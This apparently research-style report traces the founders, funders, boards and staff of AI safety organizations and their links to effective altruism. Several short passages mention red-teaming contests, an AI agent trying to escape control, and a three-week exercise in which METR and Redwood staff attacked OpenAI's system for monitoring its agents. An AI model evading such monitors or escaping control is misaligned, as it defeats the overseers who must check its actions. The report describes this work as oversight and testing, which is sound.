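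Haize Labs might also meet the broad threshold, but the evidence is even weaker. One of its early job advertisements, *Research Intern, Fundamental Safety Tooling for LLMs*, appeared in a list of opportunities on an effective altruism (EA) website. If Haize placed it there, the company used an EA channel for some of its first hiring. But such lists often include vacancies collected from elsewhere, and a firm hiring people to test language models would want to reach the lists' readers whether or not it had ties to EA.

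The older network is also producing more of these founders. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, now urges people to start companies that build safety into products, and suggests ideas such as model audits and safety-linked insurance. Future founders may therefore learn about AI risk from a nonprofit and raise their first money from a venture fund. Firms could also hire more people from outside the network, since Apollo now tells applicants that they don't need a formal background in AI safety.

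### The risk of drifting away from safety

Hobbhahn (2026) published *The case for AGI safety products*, a defence of safety companies, on the day Apollo announced its conversion. He argued that companies work well when improving the product for customers also makes the most advanced AI systems safer. For example, a monitor that stops a coding agent from leaking passwords might, with some changes, catch a more capable agent trying to escape control. He also expected automated safety research to become expensive. He thought an organization might usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for it in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that investors would provide such sums faster than donors.

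He admitted that his argument depends almost entirely on whether lessons from today's products will apply to future systems. Anyone who thinks safety mainly needs theoretical breakthroughs should reject it, and he thought theory groups such as MIRI and ARC should stay nonprofit. He noted that the IT security market is worth 5% to 10% of the IT market, which is close to Ho's guess about AI. His market estimate needs some care because most of that spending would probably go toward leaks, fraud and misuse, which customers already notice, and much less toward models that deceive their developers.

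Hobbhahn was most worried about being "pulled sideways". An AI company that buys safety tests may also want capability tests or training environments for its models, and pay more for those. Or AI companies may turn out to be too small a market, so the firm starts selling to ordinary businesses with different problems. Someone can usually argue that the more profitable choice also helps safety in the long run, and Hobbhahn thought that he, like others, might be too easily persuaded.

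Eight months later, Haize Labs moved in roughly the second direction. According to Dina (2026) in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, Beacon, a Toronto company that owns 45 software firms, bought it in September 2026 for an undisclosed price. Haize's team became Beacon's applied AI research group. Tang will lead work on the AI system that Beacon installs across its firms, whose customers include campgrounds and construction companies. He said the harder problem was making AI useful to the businesses where most people work.

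Tang may have preferred this work, since Haize had already run a free programme for small businesses. Investors may also have had some influence. General Catalyst led Haize's seed round and, a few months before the sale, co-led a $225 million investment in Beacon. Without a price, it is impossible to tell whether Haize was succeeding when it was sold or was struggling and needed a buyer. The sale left AI companies with one fewer independent tester, and Haize had no mission director who could have objected.

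A reader of Hobbhahn's post thought his concern was misplaced. The reader argued that many successful start-ups change direction at least once, so founders should first sell whatever people want to buy and return to safety later with more money and a larger team. This is probably sound business advice, but it assumes that the founders will still be in charge by then, and Haize's founders now work for someone else.

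### When the company under test is the customer

Gray Swan has the most obvious conflict of interest among these firms. Its co-founder, Kolter, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel that can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI also pays Gray Swan to test its models.

OpenAI disclosed Kolter's position at Gray Swan when he joined its board, and Kolter lists both roles on his website. Gray Swan's funding announcement names OpenAI as a customer and Kolter as chief scientist but leaves out his seat on OpenAI's board. Madrona mentions the seat twice, both times as a credential. There is no sign that the two roles have affected a release decision. He could easily stay out of decisions about Gray Swan's contracts, but if he also stepped aside whenever the committee discussed a model that Gray Swan had tested, he would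 miss much of its work.

To limit conflicts of interest, Apollo Research charges a market price, refuses work in which payment depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluations. These rules address the most obvious ways of buying a good result, but they don't cover Apollo's investors, some of whom could own shares in the companies it tests. They also can't stop a disappointed customer from hiring a different evaluator next time.

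Gray Swan has more than 20 customers, which makes it less dependent on any one of them, but the AI companies give it credibility as well as fees. Its investors cite the system cards as proof of quality, and other businesses buy partly because OpenAI and Anthropic did. If one of those companies dropped Gray Swan, some of the other customers might wonder why.

Companies that pay for red-teaming often want the testers to succeed, because they want to find their models' weaknesses before criminals do. A firm that never found any would be of little use to them. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes for the Arena's latest contest, which paid contestants for making models fail.

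The conflict is more serious when a bad result, such as a finding that a model deceives its developers, could delay a release or embarrass the company. Who learns the result also matters. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, and participants sign nondisclosure agreements. The public learns about such tests largely from system cards, which are written by the company that paid for the testing.

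## How later leaders, boards and funders changed the lineage

Apollo replaced its legal form, funders and board at almost the same time. The older nonprofits have changed more gradually, and most of their changes appear only on team pages and in tax returns. The table compares early and recent records for six of these older nonprofits.

| Organization | Period | Leader | Board | Main donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
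| Redwood | 2021 | Nate Thomas | Thomas, Christiano, Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy |
| | 2024–2026 | Buck Shlegeris | Thomas, Shlegeris, Ammon Bartram (2024) | Coefficient Giving |
| ARC | 2021–2023 | Paul Christiano | Christiano, Karnofsky, Daniel Dewey (early 2023) | Open Philanthropy, FTX |
| | 2026 | Christiano | Christiano, Shlegeris, Ben Hoskin | Not documented |
| METR | 2023–2024 | Beth Barnes | Included Christiano, then Adam Gleave | ARC, then the Audacious Project |
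| | 2026 | Barnes | Includes Gleave, Emma Abele, Rajiv Dattani | Mixed, no amounts published |
| GovAI | 2018–2021 | Allan Dafoe | Advisory board only (2021) | Open Philanthropy |
| | 2021 onwards | Ben Garfinkel | McCauley, Ord, Toner, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ding (2024) | Open Philanthropy, SFF (to 2022) |
| Epoch | 2022 | Jaime Sevilla | Its host's board | Open Philanthropy |
| | 2026 | Sevilla | Own legal entity since about 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
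| FAR AI | 2022 | Adam Gleave | Not documented | Open Philanthropy |
| | 2025–2026 | Gleave | Includes Gleave | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF |

### Leaders

Redwood changed its leader when it separated from Constellation, the shared office it had built up. Thomas ran Redwood for two years and is now its board chair and Constellation's chief executive, according to Redwood Research. He seems to have changed jobs around the end of August 2023. Tax returns on ProPublica show that Redwood paid him $183,333 that year and a related organization, probably Constellation, paid him $91,091. Those amounts are very close to eight and four months of a $275,000 salary. Both organizations also paid Bill Zito, the chief operating officer, that year.

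Shlegeris took over a much smaller Redwood. Its spending fell from $12.6 million in 2023 to $2.9 million in 2024. The loss of the office explains some of the drop, but at least four technical staff also left during 2023. Nearly all the wages on the 2024 tax return went to Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, though Redwood may have paid others as contractors.

ARC also shrank when its evaluations team left to become METR. In 2023, ARC spent $6.3 million, of which $938,180 went to the theoretical research Christiano had founded it to do, according to its tax return, republished by Civic Intelligence. Most of the rest went to the evaluations team. ARC paid no grants that year but paid $4.6 million in 2024, when the team moved out. Most of that probably went to METR as its share of ARC's money.

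Christiano left at about the same time. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce made him head of AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute, to design and run tests of frontier models. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, became president and Christiano kept a seat on the board, according to the 2024 return on Civic Intelligence. By the autumn of 2026 Christiano was executive director again, and ARC listed Hilton as one of five full-time researchers.

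Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and still advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the AI Safety Institute's successor. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government job he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations, although the government hired him to evaluate models. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify.

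Barnes also stepped back from running METR for a time. In April 2024 its president, Emma Abele, became executive director and Barnes became head of research. Abele went on leave in February 2025 but is still an adviser and board member, according to METR's *Emma Abele*. Barnes is now chief executive again. Chris Painter, who was on the policy staff in 2024, testified to the US Senate as METR's president in September 2026.

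Barnes, Abele and Painter had all worked on the project before it became independent. The 2024 tax return on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page shows that each earned part of that year's pay from a related organization, almost certainly ARC.

Garfinkel, who took over from Dafoe at GovAI, came from the same Oxford institute. None of the six organizations appears to have hired a leader from outside its founding network. Two replaced their first leader and later brought that person back, which suggests either strong loyalty to founders or a shortage of other suitable candidates. Leadership has therefore moved away from the founding networks less than boards or funders have, even though several job titles have changed.

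### Funders leave the boards

Between April 2023 and August 2024, people from Open Philanthropy left the boards of ARC and Redwood, and GovAI formed a new board with nobody from Open Philanthropy on it. Holden Karnofsky left ARC's board in April 2023 and Redwood's that November. Paul Christiano left Redwood's board in June 2023.

Open Philanthropy kept a place on Redwood's board until August 2024 through Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy employee, who had become a director in 2023. Cotra had also sat on GovAI's first advisory board, but neither she nor GovAI's founder, Dafoe, who had joined DeepMind, was a director when GovAI set up its own legal entity in 2024. GovAI's new board therefore had no one from DeepMind or from Open Philanthropy, its main funder.

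Redwood's anonymous critics had complained about Karnofsky's board seat in March 2023. There is no evidence on record that they caused his departure, and the choice of another Open Philanthropy employee to replace him makes that less likely.

Redwood still depends heavily on money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), although the funder no longer has a seat on its board. Redwood received only $9,659 in contributions in 2024 and lived on its reserves. By 2026, however, Coefficient Giving was paying it a $36 million grant, which is larger than all the grants Open Philanthropy published for Redwood and Constellation from 2021 to 2023 combined (about $28.4 million).

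Epoch may be an exception to this pattern. Its tax return, signed in November 2025 and republished by Civic Intelligence, lists Tom Davidson as vice president. Davidson advised Epoch at its launch while working for Open Philanthropy, though he may have left the funder before becoming vice president. The return also lists Tamay Besiroglu as president, but he had left Epoch months before it was signed, so it probably covers the previous year.

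People who run other safety organizations now hold several of the seats:

| Person | Main job | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | Chief executive, Redwood | Director, ARC |
| Nate Thomas | Chief executive, Constellation | Board chair, Redwood |
| Adam Gleave | Chief executive, FAR AI | Director, METR |
| Paul Christiano | Executive director, ARC | Director, OpenAI Foundation |
| Kyle Scott | Treasurer, ARC | Secretary and treasurer, METR (2024) |
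| Beth Barnes | Chief executive, METR | On LawZero's website, role not stated |

Gleave is also on the boards of the Safe AI Forum and the London Initiative for Safe AI, according to his website. Christiano was a director of Redwood until 2023, and Shlegeris was a director of ARC by 2024, so each has had a vote on the other's board. ARC needed more directors because, after Karnofsky left, it had only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, and Christiano was running the charity.

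Scott probably held both jobs because the new organization needed someone to handle its accounts. In 2024 METR paid him $141,577 and ARC paid him $94,127. He was still ARC's treasurer in 2026. Christiano does not appear on METR's 2024 return, so he probably left its board around the time he joined the government.

Directors from other safety organizations understand the work, and unlike a funder's employees, they have no say over the next big grant. But they hire from the same small pool and apply to some of the same donors. A director who expects to need a colleague's help next year may find it hard to vote against them now. Control has moved away from the main funder at ARC, Redwood and GovAI, but most of it has stayed with people already in the network.

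### Epoch and Mechanize

In April 2025 three Epoch employees, Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced that they had left to start a company called Mechanize. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch and was its associate director. The three planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise whole jobs, and their stated aim was to make it possible to automate the entire economy. A fourth employee also left for the new company, according to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025).

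Many commenters on the EA Forum were upset that people who had worked at an organization with AI safety funding now wanted to speed AI up. Epoch had reposted Mechanize's announcement and wished its founders luck, which some took as an endorsement. Another question was whether Mechanize should pay for any use of Epoch's tests.

One commenter asked whether Epoch owed its donors a refund. In early 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, so it might still have been spending gifts from people who thought it shared their worries. The commenter accepted that donors had arguably received the forecasts and data they paid for.

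That view of the money seems better, since Epoch had promised research and published it. Other commenters pointed out that the Mechanize founders had openly argued against the usual case for AI risk, so their choice should not have surprised anyone who had followed them. Still, Epoch had looked for donors and staff on the EA Forum, so readers there could reasonably have assumed that it shared more of their aims than it did.

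Sevilla, Epoch's director, had also changed his mind. He wrote in the discussion that he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He now favoured faster AI development overall, partly because he wanted his older relatives to live long enough to benefit. He was less worried about a violent AI takeover than about concentrated power and people gradually losing influence. Some commenters called this selfish, and others replied that plenty of effective altruists care more about their own families than about strangers.

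Sevilla stayed at Epoch and said that its staff held a range of views. That June he described the organization as neutral on whether advancing AI will benefit society. He named Apollo and Mechanize as organizations that former staff had founded on very different beliefs. He wrote that Epoch had not set out to incubate either, but that he thought it natural for staff to leave when their aims changed.

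Epoch does not appear to have lost its main funder over the dispute. Epoch AI's *Funders* dates an $8.5 million grant from Open Philanthropy to April 2025, the month of the announcement. The funder may well have decided on that grant before it knew about Mechanize. But it had 18 months to consider the dispute before October 2026, when, under the name Coefficient Giving, it gave Epoch $22,732,096. Its earlier grants to Epoch totalled $25.1 million.

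Since the start of 2025, Coefficient Giving has supplied about 94% of the donations for which Epoch publishes an amount, down from almost 99% before then. Epoch's reliance on this funder has changed little, even though its founders have moved away from the views of many effective altruists. This makes it harder to infer recipients' beliefs from a list of grants. Coefficient Giving presumably wants good data on AI progress whatever Epoch's director thinks about it.

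Epoch also works for the companies it studies. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its collaborations and consultations since 2024. The best-known project is FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch admitted that it had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked, and promised to tell everyone in future. It invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, so it has a small financial interest in the industry's success.

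### METR's donors

METR is much stricter about company money, and its donors have changed more than those of the other five. Its funders now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, three large foundations with no roots in effective altruism. METR also lists the British government's AI Security Institute, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and technology founders such as Dylan Field. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

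METR's list of funders still includes members of the older network. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has recommended grants to METR, and pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, a German charity that directs donations to causes it considers effective, have contributed. Coefficient Giving is not named, but it may still have contributed, since the list ends with "many others" and pooled funds can include money from unnamed donors.

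METR does not publish how much each donor gave, so its donor list is hard to interpret. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than five times its total revenue for 2024. If Pew and Packard supplied most of that money, METR has largely left its original funding network. But if most of it came from SFF and Longview, listing Pew and Packard makes METR's funding look more diverse than it is. The best evidence that METR has largely left its original network is the Audacious Project's earlier grant of about $17 million, because it came from mainstream philanthropy and its size is public.

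METR refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or "at the direction of" such employees, a rule it repeats in *Why donate?*. The phrase "at the direction of" matters because many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, in which a charity legally owns the money and the donor recommends where it should go. Without that phrase, an Anthropic engineer could have given to METR through such a fund, which would have appeared as the donor.

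The rule could cost METR large donations. Many people with ties to effective altruism (EA) now work at AI companies, and some could become major donors by selling their shares. METR has ruled out direct gifts from these employees for as long as they keep their jobs, which separates it from part of the EA network as well as from the companies.

METR's published rule covers employees but does not mention former employees or outside shareholders. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, so METR could receive money from an Anthropic investor through SFF without breaking the rule. A shareholder who gives through a fund with independent recommenders has less influence than one who gives directly, but may have far more at stake in Anthropic than a junior employee.

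FAR AI now receives money from Schmidt Sciences as well as from EA-linked funders. ARC's donors are harder to trace, but Cause IQ records gifts of $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, and $1,500,000 from Effective Ventures' American charity. Both donors belong to the EA network or work closely with it, so there is no sign that ARC's funding has shifted far from that network.

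### Where the staff went

METR has drawn on the older network more for its staff than for its newest donors. Its late-2026 staff list includes Cotra and Greenblatt. Cotra had helped direct Open Philanthropy's work on AI, endorsed Redwood at its launch and later joined its board. Greenblatt had been Redwood's chief scientist. Lucas Sato, another member of METR's technical staff, was on ARC's payroll in 2024.

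METR may also have a link to Effective Ventures, which hosted many EA projects. METR's 2024 tax return lists a Ben West among its technical staff, and Civic Intelligence's *Ben West* lists someone of that name as interim managing director of Effective Ventures' American charity in 2023. The site matches people by name alone, so another record is needed to confirm that they are the same person.

Barnes has disputed the idea that METR draws heavily on people already working in AI safety. In an online discussion, she said that only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining, and that she tracks this because she does not want to pull people away from other good work.

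Another participant replied that about half the people on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years, and gave 14 examples. They included Kit Harris, who had spent seven years at Longview, which now donates to METR, and Jasmine Dhaliwal, a former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. Barnes answered that several of the 14 had been students, grantmakers or policy staff and so did not count as technical safety researchers.

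Barnes's narrower count is the right one for judging whether METR takes scarce researchers from other groups. The longer list is more useful for tracing networks, because a former grantmaker brings contacts and shared assumptions even if they have never trained a model. By that list, METR's staff remain close to its founding network, although one person compiled it from memory and included only the people they recognized.

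METR has also been recruiting elsewhere. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes hires from leading doctoral programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. Recruiting from doctoral programmes could bring in people with no earlier tie to the field. FAR AI has kept strong academic connections. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists collaborators at MIT, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, and Mark Nitzberg, who advises FAR AI, is executive director of the Berkeley centre where Gleave trained.

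Many of the people who left nonprofits went to AI companies. Barnes named Roger, Daniel Ziegler, Tao Lin and Kshitij Sachan, all formerly at Redwood, among the safety researchers she believed had gone to Anthropic, though she warned that her list probably contained a couple of mistakes. She thought Anthropic had taken far more experienced safety researchers than METR had. Someone at METR who assesses Anthropic may therefore be checking the work of former colleagues from another nonprofit, even if they have never worked at a company.

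In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Their shared background did not stop them from finding several new weaknesses, which was awkward for the company. But the two organizations are too close to count as independent checks, because Redwood's board chair runs the research centre where METR has its office, and Redwood's former chief scientist now works at METR.

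## What share of organizations came from each network

Redwood and METR are unusually close, so they are a poor guide to how the rest of the field began. Looking at many organizations gives a fairer picture, but the share attributed to each network still varies greatly depending on how much evidence of a link someone requires and whether they count organizations, staff or research papers.

The table covers 24 organizations whose origins are described in earlier sections. It leaves out companies that build frontier models, such as Anthropic, and organizations whose early records are too thin to classify them, such as Palisade Research and Concordia AI. The last column gives the highest threshold for a link to effective altruism (EA) that each organization met at its founding.

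| Organization | Year | Main founders' earlier post | First host | First known institutional funder | EA threshold met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Unknown | None known | Unknown | None |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Philosopher | Oxford | James Martin's gift to Oxford | None |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Two academics, Skype co-founder | Cambridge | Unknown | None |
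| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Berkeley professor | Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | Broad |
| AI Now | 2017 | Microsoft, Google | New York University | Unknown | None |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 2018 | No individual founder | Nuffield Foundation | Nuffield Foundation | None |
| GovAI | 2018 | Yale researcher | Oxford | Open Philanthropy | Broad (middle if dated to 2021) |
| CSET | 2019 | Head of a US research agency | Georgetown | Open Philanthropy | Broad |
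| Encode | 2020 | School student | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| ARC | 2021 | OpenAI | None known | Open Philanthropy | Middle |
| DAIR | 2021 | Google | Code for Science and Society | Ford, MacArthur and others | None |
| Redwood | 2021 | MIRI | None known | Open Philanthropy | Middle |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | 2022 | Berkeley doctoral student | None known | FTX | Broad |
| Epoch | 2022 | Doctoral student | Rethink Priorities | Open Philanthropy | Middle |
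| FAR AI | 2022 | Berkeley doctoral student | None known | Open Philanthropy | Broad |
| Apollo | 2023 | Doctoral student, Epoch | Rethink Priorities | Open Philanthropy | Broad (middle if Epoch counts as EA) |
| METR | 2023 | OpenAI | ARC | ARC | Middle |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Broad |
| Goodfire | 2024 | Recruiting software company | None known | Venture capital | None |
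| Gray Swan | 2024 | Carnegie Mellon academics | None known | Unknown | Broad |
| Haize Labs | 2024 | Harvard graduates | None known | General Catalyst | Unclear |
| Transluce | 2024 | Berkeley professor, MIT scientist | None known | Unknown | Broad |
| LawZero | 2025 | Montréal professor | Mila | Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and others | Broad |
| AVERI | 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Coefficient Giving and others | Broad |

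The classifications are original to this table, and no outside researcher has checked them. "None" means only that no link is on record. The 24 organizations are not a random sample, since most had already attracted attention from journalists, critics or large donors. Open Philanthropy, unlike many other donors, publishes its grants, so an organization with EA money is easier to document than one without it. This probably makes the EA share too high.

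### One set of facts, several shares

Fifteen of the 24 organizations (63%) meet the broad threshold, which requires evidence of any one kind. Haize Labs would be the sixteenth if its early job advertisement on an EA website counted as evidence.

Only ARC, Redwood, Epoch and METR (four organizations, or 17%) clearly meet the middle threshold, which requires two independent kinds of evidence, at least one of them about people. The count rises to six (25%) with GovAI and Apollo, but whether they qualify depends on the choice of date and on how one regards Epoch. The true number could be higher because some records are missing. Transluce would also qualify if one of its unnamed first donors was an EA funder.

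None of the 24 organizations meets the strict threshold, because no founder is known to have publicly called themselves an effective altruist. The true number is almost certainly higher, since nobody has searched every founder's old posts and interviews. Redwood recruited effective altruists for its first bootcamp, and it would be surprising if none of its founders had ever called themselves one.

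Someone could therefore put the EA share at "almost two thirds" or "one in six" without inventing anything, depending on whether they wanted it to look large or small.

Most of the difference comes from money. If funding, hosting and stipends did not count, the broad total would fall from 15 to six: ARC, Redwood, Epoch, METR, the AI Futures Project and Transluce. GovAI and Apollo could again raise the total to eight. CAIS, FAR AI and LawZero would drop out, although EA-linked funders gave large sums to all three early on.

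But funding matters too. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith asked Alexander Berger whether organizations like Redwood would exist without philanthropic money. Berger said they clearly would not. He runs the main funder, so he has an interest in thinking so, but he is probably right about Redwood, which got at least 81% of its money from one donor in its first three years. Still, we can infer little about where an organization's founders came from by knowing that it depended on a donor.

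The year of founding also makes a difference:

| Founded | Organizations | Broad | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2020 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2021–2023 | 8 | 7 | 4 (5 with Apollo) |
| 2024–2026 | 7 | 5 (6 with Haize Labs) | 0 |

All four clear middle cases started within three years, when Open Philanthropy had money for new organizations and founders had few other sources of funding. Later founders could also turn to venture funds and large foundations. Some of the decline after 2023 may only reflect poorer records, because the first donors of Transluce and the AI Futures Project are unknown. DAIR is the only organization from 2021 to 2023 with no link to EA, and some people would not count it as part of the field. Excluding DAIR, AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute raises the broad share for the whole table to 15 of 21 (71%).

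### Academic, industry and rationalist founders

The shares are different when the organizations are sorted by where their founders previously worked or studied. Twelve of the 24 had main founders from universities, including Haize's recent graduates and Marius Hobbhahn, who was finishing a doctorate when he started Apollo. Seven had founders from technology companies. The other five, MIRI, the Ada Lovelace Institute, CSET, Encode and Redwood, have little in common.

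No main founder came straight from a job at an EA charity, unless Hobbhahn's part-time post at Epoch counts as one. Yet nine of the 12 organizations with university founders meet the broad EA threshold, as do four of the seven with founders from companies. About half the organizations in this table have university founders and almost two thirds are linked to EA, with heavy overlap between the two groups.

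At least five organizations meet a broad threshold for a link to the rationalist community. MIRI helped create that community, Buck Shlegeris came to Redwood from MIRI, and Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at AI Impacts, which was close to the community. Transluce posted its launch letter on LessWrong, and LawZero's first supporters included Jaan Tallinn. This count is less reliable than the EA count because most of the available records concern EA funders. All but MIRI also meet the broad EA threshold.

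A broad test for the rationalist network can include some surprising organizations. Campos and Schiff report that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor, who became the company's first investor. If Thiel's money counted as rationalist money, Google's main AI laboratory would have rationalist origins. Few people would find that description useful, although the introduction plainly mattered to DeepMind.

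### A longer list of organizations

Recalculating the shares from a bigger list would show how much they depend on the choice of these 24 organizations. Stephen McAleese posted two bigger lists on the EA Forum in 2025. One had 70 organizations doing technical safety research, with the equivalent of 645 full-time staff. The other had 45 organizations doing non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, with 489 staff.

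McAleese looked for organizations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and described the final figures as intuitive guesses. He wanted to measure the field's growth, so he recorded when each organization started but nothing about its founders or first donors.

The lists have some errors. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese acknowledged the mistake and said he would remove a row. Palisade Research is listed as founded in 2024, though its researchers were already publishing in October 2023. Six organizations appear on both lists: MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI, CAIS, Epoch and the UK AI Security Institute. This is reasonable when adding up staff, since they do both kinds of work, but anyone counting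 organizations has to merge the duplicate entries.

Other problems are matters of judgement. The technical list includes professors' research groups and two individuals as well as companies and charities. The non-technical list includes Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, alongside organizations it might fund. It also includes AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, two of the three organizations whose place in the field is disputed.

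Commenters were most concerned about omissions. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wrote that the technical list left out many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. He also thought the method missed academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organization. His own centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese listed. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said McAleese's count of 25 people there was too high, since perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI.

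Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years were higher than in his 2022 attempt, and calculated that if this pattern continued, the new figures would be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had added more organizations and now assumed each one had always had its current number of staff, which inflates the estimates for early years.

McAleese's lists also seem to undercount venture-backed companies. Ryan Kidd's *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* names six venture-backed AI security start-ups, and only one of them, Virtue AI, is on the lists. If most of the missing companies have ordinary investors and customers, like others in Gray Swan's market, including them would lower the EA share.

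After removing the duplicate and merging the six shared entries, 108 organizations remain. They include 21 from the classification table, which is every organization in it except DAIR, Haize Labs and AVERI. Of these, 14 meet the broad EA threshold and seven do not. The other 87 are unclassified, so the broad EA share could be anywhere from 13% (14 of 108), if none of them meet the threshold, to 94% (101 of 108), if all of them do.

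The 87 include Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities, so the true share is above 13%. They also include Meta's safety team and the European AI Office, so 94% is very unlikely. The range is still wide enough that the 63% from the smaller table can't be assumed to describe the whole field.

University groups are the clearest gap in the smaller table. At least 15 of the 69 distinct entries on McAleese's technical list are university groups or centres, but the table includes only two, FHI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. People rarely write down how a professor's group was founded, because it begins when the university appoints the professor. Many of these groups would probably count as academic by host and founder, but some have received Open Philanthropy grants and would also meet the broad threshold.

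Researchers with other purposes include different organizations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected safety papers by starting from 35 laboratories and a number of individual authors, then adding organizations including Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, CAIS, FAR AI and GovAI. That approach is sensible for finding papers, but using it to calculate the share of organizations from each founding network would mix charities with the companies they examine.

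### Counting staff instead of organizations

An organization with one employee counts as much as one with 50 in all the shares above. Weighting by staff gives a better idea of where people work, but a few large organizations can then decide the result. This comparison uses McAleese's staff estimates, from both lists, for the 21 organizations he and the classification table have in common:

| EA threshold | Share of organizations | Share of staff |
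|---|---|---|
| Middle, clear cases only | 4 of 21 (19%) | 70 of 311 (23%) |
| Middle, with GovAI and Apollo | 6 of 21 (29%) | 129 of 311 (41%) |
| Broad | 14 of 21 (67%) | 217 of 311 (70%) |
| Broad, after adding the UK AI Security Institute as unlinked | 14 of 22 (64%) | 217 of 386 (56%) |

Weighting by staff hardly changes the broad share of the 21 organizations. It changes the middle share a lot once GovAI and Apollo are included, because McAleese lists 40 staff at GovAI, more than at any other organization in the comparison. Dating GovAI to 2021 rather than 2018 changes the share of organizations by five percentage points and the share of staff by 13.

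The last row adds the UK AI Security Institute to show how much one large organization can change the shares. McAleese put this government body at 75 staff across the two lists. For this example, it is assumed to have had no link to EA at its founding. Adding it lowers the broad share of organizations by three points and the share of staff by 14.

Besides the faults already described, the staff figures are for 2025, while the verdicts describe each organization's start. FHI adds 10 people to the total even though it closed in 2024. A person who joined METR from a doctoral programme in 2025 counts towards the EA-linked staff because of who hosted and trained METR's founder years earlier. The weighted share therefore measures the proportion of staff who work at organizations with EA-linked origins, not how many effective altruists work in AI safety.

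### Counting papers

In 2026, a project with a small grant from BlueDot Impact used a language model to identify AI safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Based on titles and abstracts, the model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers. The count excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

The team then listed safety organizations, training programmes and funders and searched the papers' full texts for those names. A language model checked whether each name was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a passing mention. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose text the team could obtain, about 600 (26%) had a verified link to something on the list. Open Philanthropy received credit in 120 papers (5%). The next most credited philanthropic funder was the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers.

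The 26% is the share of safety research linked to any tracked organization, which is not the same as the EA network's share. A paper by DeepMind researchers with no ties to EA still counts. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the papers, and OpenAI staff on 74. The list also includes Mila, which the team credited with leading 46 papers, though it admitted that its rules had been generous to Mila.

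The 5% for Open Philanthropy is a better measure of EA money, but it is an undercount. It leaves out papers from organizations that Open Philanthropy supports if the authors did not thank Open Philanthropy by name. The team looked only at each paper's first page and the start of its acknowledgments, and estimated that it had missed around 10% of affiliations.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a tracked organization or funder. By 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. Nine papers are too few to make much of the 2019 percentage. But papers without a link grew from four to 804 over the same period, so most of the growth has come from researchers outside the organizations people usually mean by "the AI safety community".

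Much of the work by the nonprofits in the classification table never goes to a conference, so this does not show that they are becoming unimportant. The team found only nine papers on AI control, the field McAleese lists as Redwood's main one, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. METR's risk reports would not be in the data. A count of papers favours universities, where careers depend on publishing at these conferences.

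*What holds AI safety together*, by social science doctoral students, studies co-authorship in 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. It links people or institutions that had published together. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers, but elite universities were more central to the network because the companies collaborated less with others. Under 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the authors who did most to connect different parts of the network.

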